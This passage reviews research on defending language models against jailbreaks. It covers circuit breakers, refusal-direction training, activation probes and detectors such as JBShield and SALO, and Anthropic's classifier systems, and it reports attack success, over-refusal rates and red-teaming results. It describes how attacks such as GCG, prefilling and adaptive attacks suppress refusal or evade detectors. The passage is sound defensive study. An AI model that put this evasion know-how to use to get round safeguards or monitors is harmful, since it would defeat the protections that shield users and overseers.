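Circuit breaker training disrupts the internal states that lead a model to write harmful answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reason that a model must pass through such states to write one, so disrupting them should make the answer break down however a jailbreak defeats refusal.

The method fine-tunes the model while keeping a frozen copy of the original for comparison. Let x be an activation in the original and x′ the corresponding activation in the new model. The loss has two parts:

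on harmful text: max(0, cos(x′, x))

on text to preserve: |x′ − x|

The first part is zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. For example, if the original activation on a harmful answer was (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) would make this part zero. The second part penalises any change in activations on ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, on refusals. A model that refuses well rarely enters the harmful states, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from its harmful training examples and kept only the answers.

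On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% and prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%. On Mistral-7B, which started with much weaker safety training, GCG's success rate fell from 88.7% to 11.2% and prefilling's from 95.0% to 4.9%. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. Llama 3 refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%, and Mistral refused 3.4%, up from 2.0%.

Zou and colleagues also checked that the method changes the model's activations as intended. When they prefilled a harmful answer, the trained Llama 3's activations diverged sharply from the original model's before it had generated a word of its own. The divergence started at layer 10, the first of the two layers that the training targeted. The protection seems to depend on which harms the training covers. When the researchers trained on one category at a time, the models resisted requests from that category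 best, and training on cybercrime generalised less well than training on broader categories.

The original tests included an attack that optimises the input vectors directly, without restricting them to real tokens. It succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3, both with circuit breakers. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the test with a stronger version of the attack, and counted it as successful if any of several answers was harmful. This version succeeded 100% of the time on both models and on three chat models without circuit breakers.

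Schwinn and Geisler call this kind of attack unrealistic for commercial models because it requires access to the model's internals, and their result doesn't show that a GCG suffix would work as well. But it does undermine the stronger claim that circuit breakers remove the ability to produce harmful answers. The models could still produce them, so the training must have redirected the representations that its examples evoked and left the model other ways to produce harmful answers.

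### Training with the refusal direction removed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, began with an experiment that earlier work on the refusal direction had lacked. They collected successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, made with GCG and three other methods, and restored the component along the refusal direction while the model answered:

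x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x) + m

Here m is the average component along r̂ for the same kind of harmful requests without an attack. Suppose r̂ is (1, 0) and m is 4. If a suffix has moved an activation to (1, 6), the defence changes it to (4, 6), leaving the suffix's other changes in place. All four attacks succeeded far less often, with no visible loss in answer quality.

This intervention provides causal evidence, but like others that restore refusal, it doesn't quite establish what the attacks had changed, because adding this direction makes models refuse harmless requests too. The direction may also represent harm more than refusal, since Yu and colleagues describe taking it from the last token of the user's turn.

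The defence simulates an attack by removing the direction during training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests, removing the direction on some of them so that the model had to learn to refuse without it. Training alters the activations, so they recomputed the direction every four steps. They also included harmless requests with helpful answers, leaving the direction in place for those.

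To justify using ablation as a stand-in for real attacks, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions and found that versions of the refusal direction from the last few layers were among the most damaging to refusal. This is a weak test, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is unlikely to have much to do with refusal.

The training experiment has a better control, a model trained on the same data with no ablation. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three automated judges.

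| Model and attack | Original | Same data, no ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 63.5 | 57.5 | 16.6 |
| Gemma-7B, GCG | 61.4 | 54.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, direction removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, direction removed | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B, direction removed | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

More refusal data alone did little against GCG, so most of the improvement must come from the ablation. That fits the idea that GCG suppresses the refusal direction. But another method, which searches for damaging changes to the input vectors and never identifies a refusal direction, did about as well against GCG, with rates of 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.9%. Training the model to refuse under many kinds of disturbance may therefore be enough to resist GCG. The clear advantages of using the refusal direction were that it required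 far fewer passes through the model and gave better resistance to PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes and revises the jailbreak.

The defence made the models only slightly less useful. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.7 points, and the largest drop on XSTest was from 92.4% to 88.4%, in Mistral. The GCG attacks that still worked on Llama 3 often made it answer in another language or in slang, unlike the instructions used to compute the direction. Coalson and Hong left this defence out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce the reported results. They tested a similar method, DeepRefusal, which ablates the direction at random layers and tokens and adds prefilled harmful openings. Between 1.5% and 11.0% of GCG attacks succeeded against it across their five models.

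### Creating several refusal directions

Engineers call a safety system fail-closed if it denies access when a part breaks, and fail-open if it allows it. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, because ablating one direction is often enough to prevent refusal even when several directions can cause it. They also found that six kinds of jailbreak all weakened the usual refusal direction, by up to 83%.

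In the earlier example of a concept cone, harmful requests lay at (3, 3) and the model refused when the two numbers added up to more than 4, so removing either number was enough to stop the refusal. If the model instead refused when either number exceeded 2, removing one would leave the other at 3 and the model would still refuse, so an attack would have to weaken both.

To create this second kind of arrangement, Coalson and Hong fine-tune a model in rounds:

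1. Find a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model. The search starts from the difference in means and improves it with gradients.
2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds, and construct an operation that removes all of them together.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with that operation applied at every layer and token, while keeping its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's.

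In the first round, the model learns to refuse without its original refusal direction. A new search then finds a direction that the retrained model uses, and the second round removes both. The model can't go back to an old direction because later rounds still remove it.

Removing the directions one after another wouldn't work, because they needn't be perpendicular. Take r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an activation of (3, 2, 1). Removing the part along r₁ gives (0, 2, 1). Removing the part along r₂ then gives (−0.96, 0.72, 1), which has a component along r₁ again. The method therefore removes everything in the space that the directions span:

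x′ = x − QQᵀx

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space. In the example, this space is the plane of the first two coordinates, so the result is (0, 0, 1).

Coalson and Hong trained the model for ten rounds and kept the version that best resisted attacks on a separate set of 50 prompts. They used 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, with answers from the original model so that its style wouldn't change. Each training step takes about twice as much compute as a step of ordinary fine-tuning. The finished model runs normally, with nothing removed.

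### Results and costs

The main tests used 200 harmful prompts and six attacks. Coalson and Hong optimised GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR anew against each defended model, which is a stronger test than reusing old suffixes. The other three attacks used fixed templates or rewrote each request without adapting to the model. The figures before and after training are percentages, except for MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations out of 10.

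| Model | GCG | Average of six attacks | XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0 → 1.5 | 14.2 → 1.0 | 72 → 46 | 6.0 → 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.5 → 1.0 | 10.9 → 0.5 | 98 → 92 | 6.4 → 6.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.5 → 3.0 | 40.9 → 1.1 | 98 → 88 | 6.8 → 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.0 → 1.0 | 47.5 → 4.6 | 100 → 76 | 6.8 → 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.0 → 2.0 | 28.5 → 1.1 | 94 → 96 | 7.0 → 7.1 |

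Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by less than one point in every model. The main drawback is over-refusal, which varied widely between models. Gemma-2-9B went from answering every harmless but suspicious-sounding request to refusing about a quarter of them, while Qwen2.5 did not get worse and may have improved. The test used only 50 XSTest prompts, so a difference of a few points means little. Gemma-2-9B also had the highest remaining attack success rate. FlipAttack, which disguises the wording of a request, still succeeded against it 21.5% of the time, down from 82.0%.

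On Granite-4.1-8B, a 2026 model, the average success rate of the six attacks fell from 46.0% to 1.9%. GCG succeeded against the fail-closed version on 10% of the 50 prompts tried, compared with 4% for the DeepRefusal version. However, the DeepRefusal version answered only 38% of XSTest requests, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

A more persistent attack, which tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, still succeeded on 14% of requests to the defended Llama 2 and 12% to the defended Gemma-2-2B, down from 98% and 82% without the defence. The tests covered only models with at most 14 billion parameters and included none trained for extended reasoning, which Coalson and Hong think may compute refusal differently.

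### Whether the extra directions explain the resistance

Coalson and Hong then examined the ten directions in Llama-3-8B, the most robust of their models. Three of them, each added alone, made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests, and two more had weaker effects, so several directions can each cause refusal. When they ablated all ten together, the model still gave harmful answers to only 1% of harmful requests.

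The second result is partly expected, because the model was trained to refuse with earlier directions removed. It also implies that the model has another way to refuse that none of the ten directions captures. A comparison with a variant that removed only the newest direction in each training round is more informative. The variant also produced several directions that could cause refusal, but when the researchers ablated all of them, harmful answers rose from 0% to 97%, so a model can evidently have many refusal directions without having backups. In Gemma-2-2B, attacks succeeded about five times as often against the variant as against the full method, which is good evidence that removing the directions jointly matters.

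It is harder to tell whether real jailbreaks fail because of the backups. The first five directions were two to three times as active on plain harmful requests as on harmless ones. Jailbreaks weakened them by 10% to 58%: GCG weakened all five by 10% to 15%, while AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong conclude that some directions always stay active enough to produce a refusal.

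Almost all these attacks failed, though, so weak suppression may be a sign of failure rather than its cause. GCG also weakened all five directions by a similar amount, rather than knocking out some and sparing others. Redundancy helps most when an attack affects each direction separately. If all the directions depend on the same attention heads to process the request, a suffix that diverted those heads could weaken every direction at once. The other five directions were hardly active on any prompt, so they can't be the backups. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model nonlinear ways to refuse, which a search for directions would miss.

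Latent adversarial training, another defence in the comparison, gives a reason to doubt that backups are necessary. It trains a model to resist optimised disturbances of its activations, without looking for refusal directions. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on average across the five models, compared with 1.6% for the fail-closed method, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The Llama-3-8B model trained this way resisted nearly all the jailbreaks, yet it gave harmful answers to 51.5% of requests when one refusal direction was ablated. Making that direction harder for attacks to suppress can apparently also make a model robust.

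A failure of recovery training supports the original diagnosis more directly. FlipAttack worked as well on the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B as on the original, and it cut activity along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored that activity, the attack's success rate fell to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. This comparison rules out a general disturbance as the reason for the drop. The same control would have strengthened the restoration test by Yu and colleagues.

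Extra refusal directions may not protect a model against prefilling. When Coalson and Hong supplied 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative opening, three of the fail-closed models gave harmful answers at most 5.5% of the time, but Llama-3-8B did so 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, even though it had the best results against the six main attacks. Recovery training had nearly the opposite effect on Llama 2 when Qi and colleagues first tested it, as the model resisted prefilling better than GCG. Having a refusal signal that is hard to suppress at the end of the prompt therefore seems at least partly separate from being able to turn back partway through an answer, and training can strengthen one without the other.

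## Defences that read the model's internal activations

A developer can also leave the model unchanged, monitor its activations and block the answer when the activations resemble those of a jailbreak. Earlier results suggest two signs to look for. A suffix may suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, or it may shift the activations to a position along the refusal direction that ordinary prompts rarely reach.

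A detector can work even if it reads a signal that the model never uses. But attackers who know about the detector may be able to remove that signal without weakening their attack.

### A simple probe and its false alarms

A linear probe converts an activation x into a probability p that the prompt is harmful:

z = w·x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights w and the offset b. In an invented example, each activation is a pair of numbers, w is (2, −1), and b is −4.

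| Prompt | Activation | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday request | (1, 1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Harmless question that sounds dangerous | (3, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Harmful request with a suffix | (3.5, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Plain harmful request | (4, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |

A threshold of 0.5 catches both harmful prompts but also blocks the harmless question. A threshold of 0.7 separates these four prompts correctly, but the scores of real harmful and harmless prompts overlap, and a higher threshold misses more attacks.

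Suppose a detector catches 80% of jailbreaks and has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak, then out of a million requests the detector flags 80 of the 100 jailbreaks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are jailbreaks. Research papers often report detection at false-positive rates of 1% to 10%, which would be far too high for blocking answers in a popular chatbot.

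### Two signals at the last token

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, built a detector that measures two concepts in the activations at the last token of the prompt. To find the "toxic concept", they randomly paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtracted the activations and took the main direction of the differences. They found the "jailbreak concept" in the same way, using jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. They measured each concept at the layer where its two groups of prompts differed most.

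The detector then computes two scores for a new prompt:

toxic score = cos(x − harmless mean, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(x − harmful mean, jailbreak direction)

The detector flags a prompt only if its toxic score and jailbreak score both exceed their thresholds. In a simplified single-layer example, the harmless mean is (0, 1), the harmful mean is (4, 1), the toxic direction is (1, 0) and the jailbreak direction is (0, 1). A jailbreak at (3, 4) has a toxic score of 0.71 and a jailbreak score of 0.95. A plain harmful request at (5, 1) has a toxic score of 1 and a jailbreak score of 0. With both thresholds at 0.5, the detector flags only the jailbreak and leaves the model to refuse the plain request.

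JBShield detected jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 95% across five open models and nine kinds of attack. The test sets contained equal numbers of jailbreaks and everyday Alpaca instructions, so they included few harmless prompts that might look suspicious. The method needs 30 examples of each kind of attack. When a prompt is flagged, a second component strengthens the toxic direction in the activations and weakens the jailbreak direction. This cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

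Zhang and colleagues conclude that models recognise the harm in a jailbreak, but that the jailbreak signal overrides this recognition. They interpreted the toxic and jailbreak directions by finding the vocabulary entries that best matched each. In Mistral-7B, the toxic direction for GCG prompts matched "caution" and "warning", which supports their conclusion. But the jailbreak direction for GCG matched fragments such as "plaat" and "bekan", which have no obvious connection with compliance.

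One of their control tests also raises doubts about the toxic score. They took 850 AutoDAN prompts, which surround a request with readable prose, and replaced the harmful request with a harmless one. JBShield wrongly flagged 3% to 9% of these prompts in three models, but about 81% in Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. In those two models, the toxic score must respond partly to the surrounding prose. Other researchers who found that jailbroken prompts still scored as harmful did not run this check.

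In May 2026, Derya and Sunar reported that attacks adapted to JBShield evaded it and got harmful answers from Llama-3-8B in nearly half of attempts. The original JBShield paper had also tested adaptive attacks on that model, but found that none succeeded.

### Prompts that look neither harmful nor harmless

Derya and Sunar then built a different detector, which flags prompts whose position along the refusal direction is unusual. They compute a refusal direction at each of layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B and measure its cosine similarity with the activations at the last five tokens, which are the template tokens in Llama 3's standard chat format. This gives 15 numbers per prompt.

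Next they compare these 15 numbers, f, with those of 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones. For each group, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, they compute the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √[ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ]

This distance accounts for how much each number normally varies and which numbers tend to vary together. Suppose there are only two numbers, one from each of two layers, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that is two standard deviations above the mean at both layers has a distance of 2.1. A prompt that is two above at one layer and two below at the other has a distance of 8.9, because that combination almost never occurs.

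The detector flags prompts that are far from both groups. It therefore needs no examples of jailbreaks and does not flag plain harmful requests, which the model should refuse anyway.

With its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, the new detector caught all 164 prompts that the researchers had made to evade JBShield. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 81% of them. On nine standard kinds of jailbreak, with 50 prompts of each, it caught every prompt for five kinds and 88% of ordinary GCG attacks. It caught fewer of the attacks written in readable prose, 72% for AutoDAN and 58% for PAIR. JBShield, which used examples of each attack, did better on GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. When attackers adapted to the new detector, their best success rate was 7%.

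Derya and Sunar attribute the detector's robustness to a conflict between the attacker's aims, since suppressing refusal moves the activations away from where harmless prompts normally lie. This is plausible, and it would make the refusal direction more useful for detection than a signal the model doesn't use. The evidence for combining several layers is weaker. Layer 18 alone caught 97.6% of the prompts made to evade JBShield, so the other two layers added little in that test. All the experiments used a single model. The harmful and harmless prompts came from the usual benchmarks, so harmless requests that sound dangerous might cause more false alarms.

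### Reading every token of the request

Both detectors read only the end of the prompt, which is the part a suffix can change. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, argue that this misses the strongest evidence of harm. To locate that evidence, they used activation patching on prompt pairs such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?".

One experiment in Qwen2.5-3B copied activations from a harmful prompt into a paired harmless one, at one token and three neighbouring layers at a time, to test whether the model would then refuse. Copying them at "bomb" caused refusal even in early layers, as expected, since this amounts to swapping the word. At the question mark, copying had almost no effect in early layers but a very strong effect in the middle ones, so attention had apparently moved the harmful meaning there. The effect weakened over the next tokens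 and only partly recovered at the last one. The average over 40 pairs showed the same pattern, which agrees with earlier signs that information about harm collects on punctuation and at the end of the user's message.

A stronger effect at the question mark doesn't necessarily mean that the signal there is stronger. Every later token can attend to changed activations at the question mark, whereas changing only the last token's activations leaves those of all the other tokens as they were in the harmless prompt. For detection, it matters more that a suffix can't alter the activations at the question mark.

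Hu and colleagues call the pattern across layers and tokens a refusal trajectory, and their detector, SALO, looks for it. It takes the activations at every token from a chosen range of layers and arranges them in a grid. Small learned filters, each covering three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, slide across this grid. SALO keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the prompt and combines these into one score.

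Keeping the strongest response prevents long prompts from diluting the signal. If one token in a 20-token request produces a response of 5 and the rest produce 0, the average is 0.25. Adding 180 tokens of role-play lowers the average to 0.025, but the maximum is still 5. When the researchers replaced the maximum with an average, detection of AutoDAN attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 100% to 0%.

SALO was trained on about 5,500 prompts, after known jailbreaks were removed. Its threshold was set for a 10% false-positive rate on XSTest's harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that SALO and two simpler methods detected. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

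| Model and attack | Perplexity filter | Linear probe | SALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GCG | 100.0 | 82.9 | 88.3 |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 100.0 | 71.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | 100.0 | 64.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN | 32.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 0.0 | 32.0 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 67.2 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The perplexity filter caught every GCG suffix without using the chat model's activations, because gibberish is easy to recognise from the text. SALO's main advantage is that it works on both kinds of attack. It also beats the linear probe on GCG in all three models, but by at most 25.5 percentage points, not the 75% stated for Mistral in the paper's text.

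That advantage may come mostly from checking every token and less from the pattern across layers. A version of SALO whose filters covered one layer and one token at a time still caught 80.0% of GCG attacks on Llama, compared with 64.2% for the linear probe and 85.4% for the full version. This version did slightly better than the full one on plain harmful requests and prefilling attacks.

Hu and colleagues think SALO's success confirms that jailbreaks suppress the expression of refusal without erasing the model's earlier response to harm. For suffixes, this is partly guaranteed, because they come after the request and cannot change how the model processes it. The AutoDAN results are more informative, because its prose can come before the request and change that processing. But SALO was trained to recognise harmful prompts in general, so it may detect harmful subject matter rather than a step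 towards refusal.

In the researchers' own test, attackers who optimised against SALO both evaded it and obtained a harmful answer only 7% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that SALO depends on the model understanding the request, so it may miss encoded text. A 10% false-positive rate is also far too high for blocking. They expect the rate to be negligible on ordinary traffic but didn't measure it.

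### From text classifiers to probes at Anthropic

Anthropic's first large system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one language model to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer, and didn't use activations. Anthropic trained both models on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

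Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe three changes. First, a single classifier reads the prompt and answer together, because testers had found ways to make each look harmless when checked separately. Second, to save money, a smaller classifier screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Third, a linear probe on the chat model's activations takes over the screening from the smaller classifier.

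The probe has the same form as the invented one above, but it uses activations from all layers and scores every token. A single odd token could trigger a false alarm, so the researchers average the score z over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in deployment. With a window of four tokens, scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3 average −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27, although the third token alone would give 0.99. Scores of 2, 2, 3 and 1 average 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

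Training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to give a score partway through one. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared paragraph towards 50%. The researchers therefore weight the training loss at each token by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t. If a conversation had only two positions, with scores of −2 and 2, their weights would be 0.02 and 0.98. The harmless beginning then hardly affects the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs a great deal.

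The probe adds little computation because the chat model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain information about weapons, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

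Combining the activation classifier with the text classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, so the activations seem to contain information that the text classifiers miss. The researchers chose each classifier's weight using the same attempts they tested on, which may slightly exaggerate the improvement, although equal weights did nearly as well.

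The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. In December 2025, Anthropic tested it on live traffic without affecting users' answers. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. A rate of 5.5% would be far too high for refusals, but it is acceptable for the probe because flagging a request only triggers a second check.

### Red-teaming results and costs

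Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, defined here as single strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field. The testers used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The table shows how much computation each system uses relative to Anthropic's version of the earlier two-classifier system.

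| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is the eightfold drop in compute between the last two rows, though refusals rose slightly. Most of the reduction in refusals from the 0.38% reported for the original system had already appeared in Anthropic's later version of the same design (top row).

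Robustness is harder to compare. Reading the prompt and answer together roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities without using activations. The probe-based system has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to show that it is safer than the two systems above it. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments over the course of testing.

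In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Nobody had found one for the two-stage text classifiers either, until experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The tests also covered only weapons of these kinds, so they give little evidence of how easily someone could obtain other harmful answers from the same model.

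### Whether jailbreaks have become rarer or harder

The best independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often with their developers. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* described tests of models released up to October of that year. For certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. But protection varied between models, and the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

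This is evidence that some jailbreaks have become harder to find, but it doesn't show that they have become rarer. The institute measured how long experts needed, not how often users succeed, and a successful method can spread to people who couldn't have found it themselves. The figure of 40 compares only two models, so it doesn't describe the whole industry. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the time experts need.

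The institute's findings don't separate the effects of better refusal training, text classifiers, activation probes and account monitoring. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests with most of the leading developers, Davies reports that his team also jailbroke every frontier model. The talk's summary attributes the greater difficulty of jailbreaking to "dedicated engineering".

Anthropic's probe relies on the finding that a simple classifier can detect harm from a model's activations, which *Representation Engineering* showed in 2023 for prompts with a GCG suffix. The company trained the probe on labelled conversations, much as it trained its text classifiers. The probe doesn't use a refusal direction, identify attention heads or measure how a suffix diverts attention. Explanations of how suffixes work have therefore had little direct influence on this defence, but the more basic technique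 of reading activations has greatly reduced the computation needed to check every conversation.
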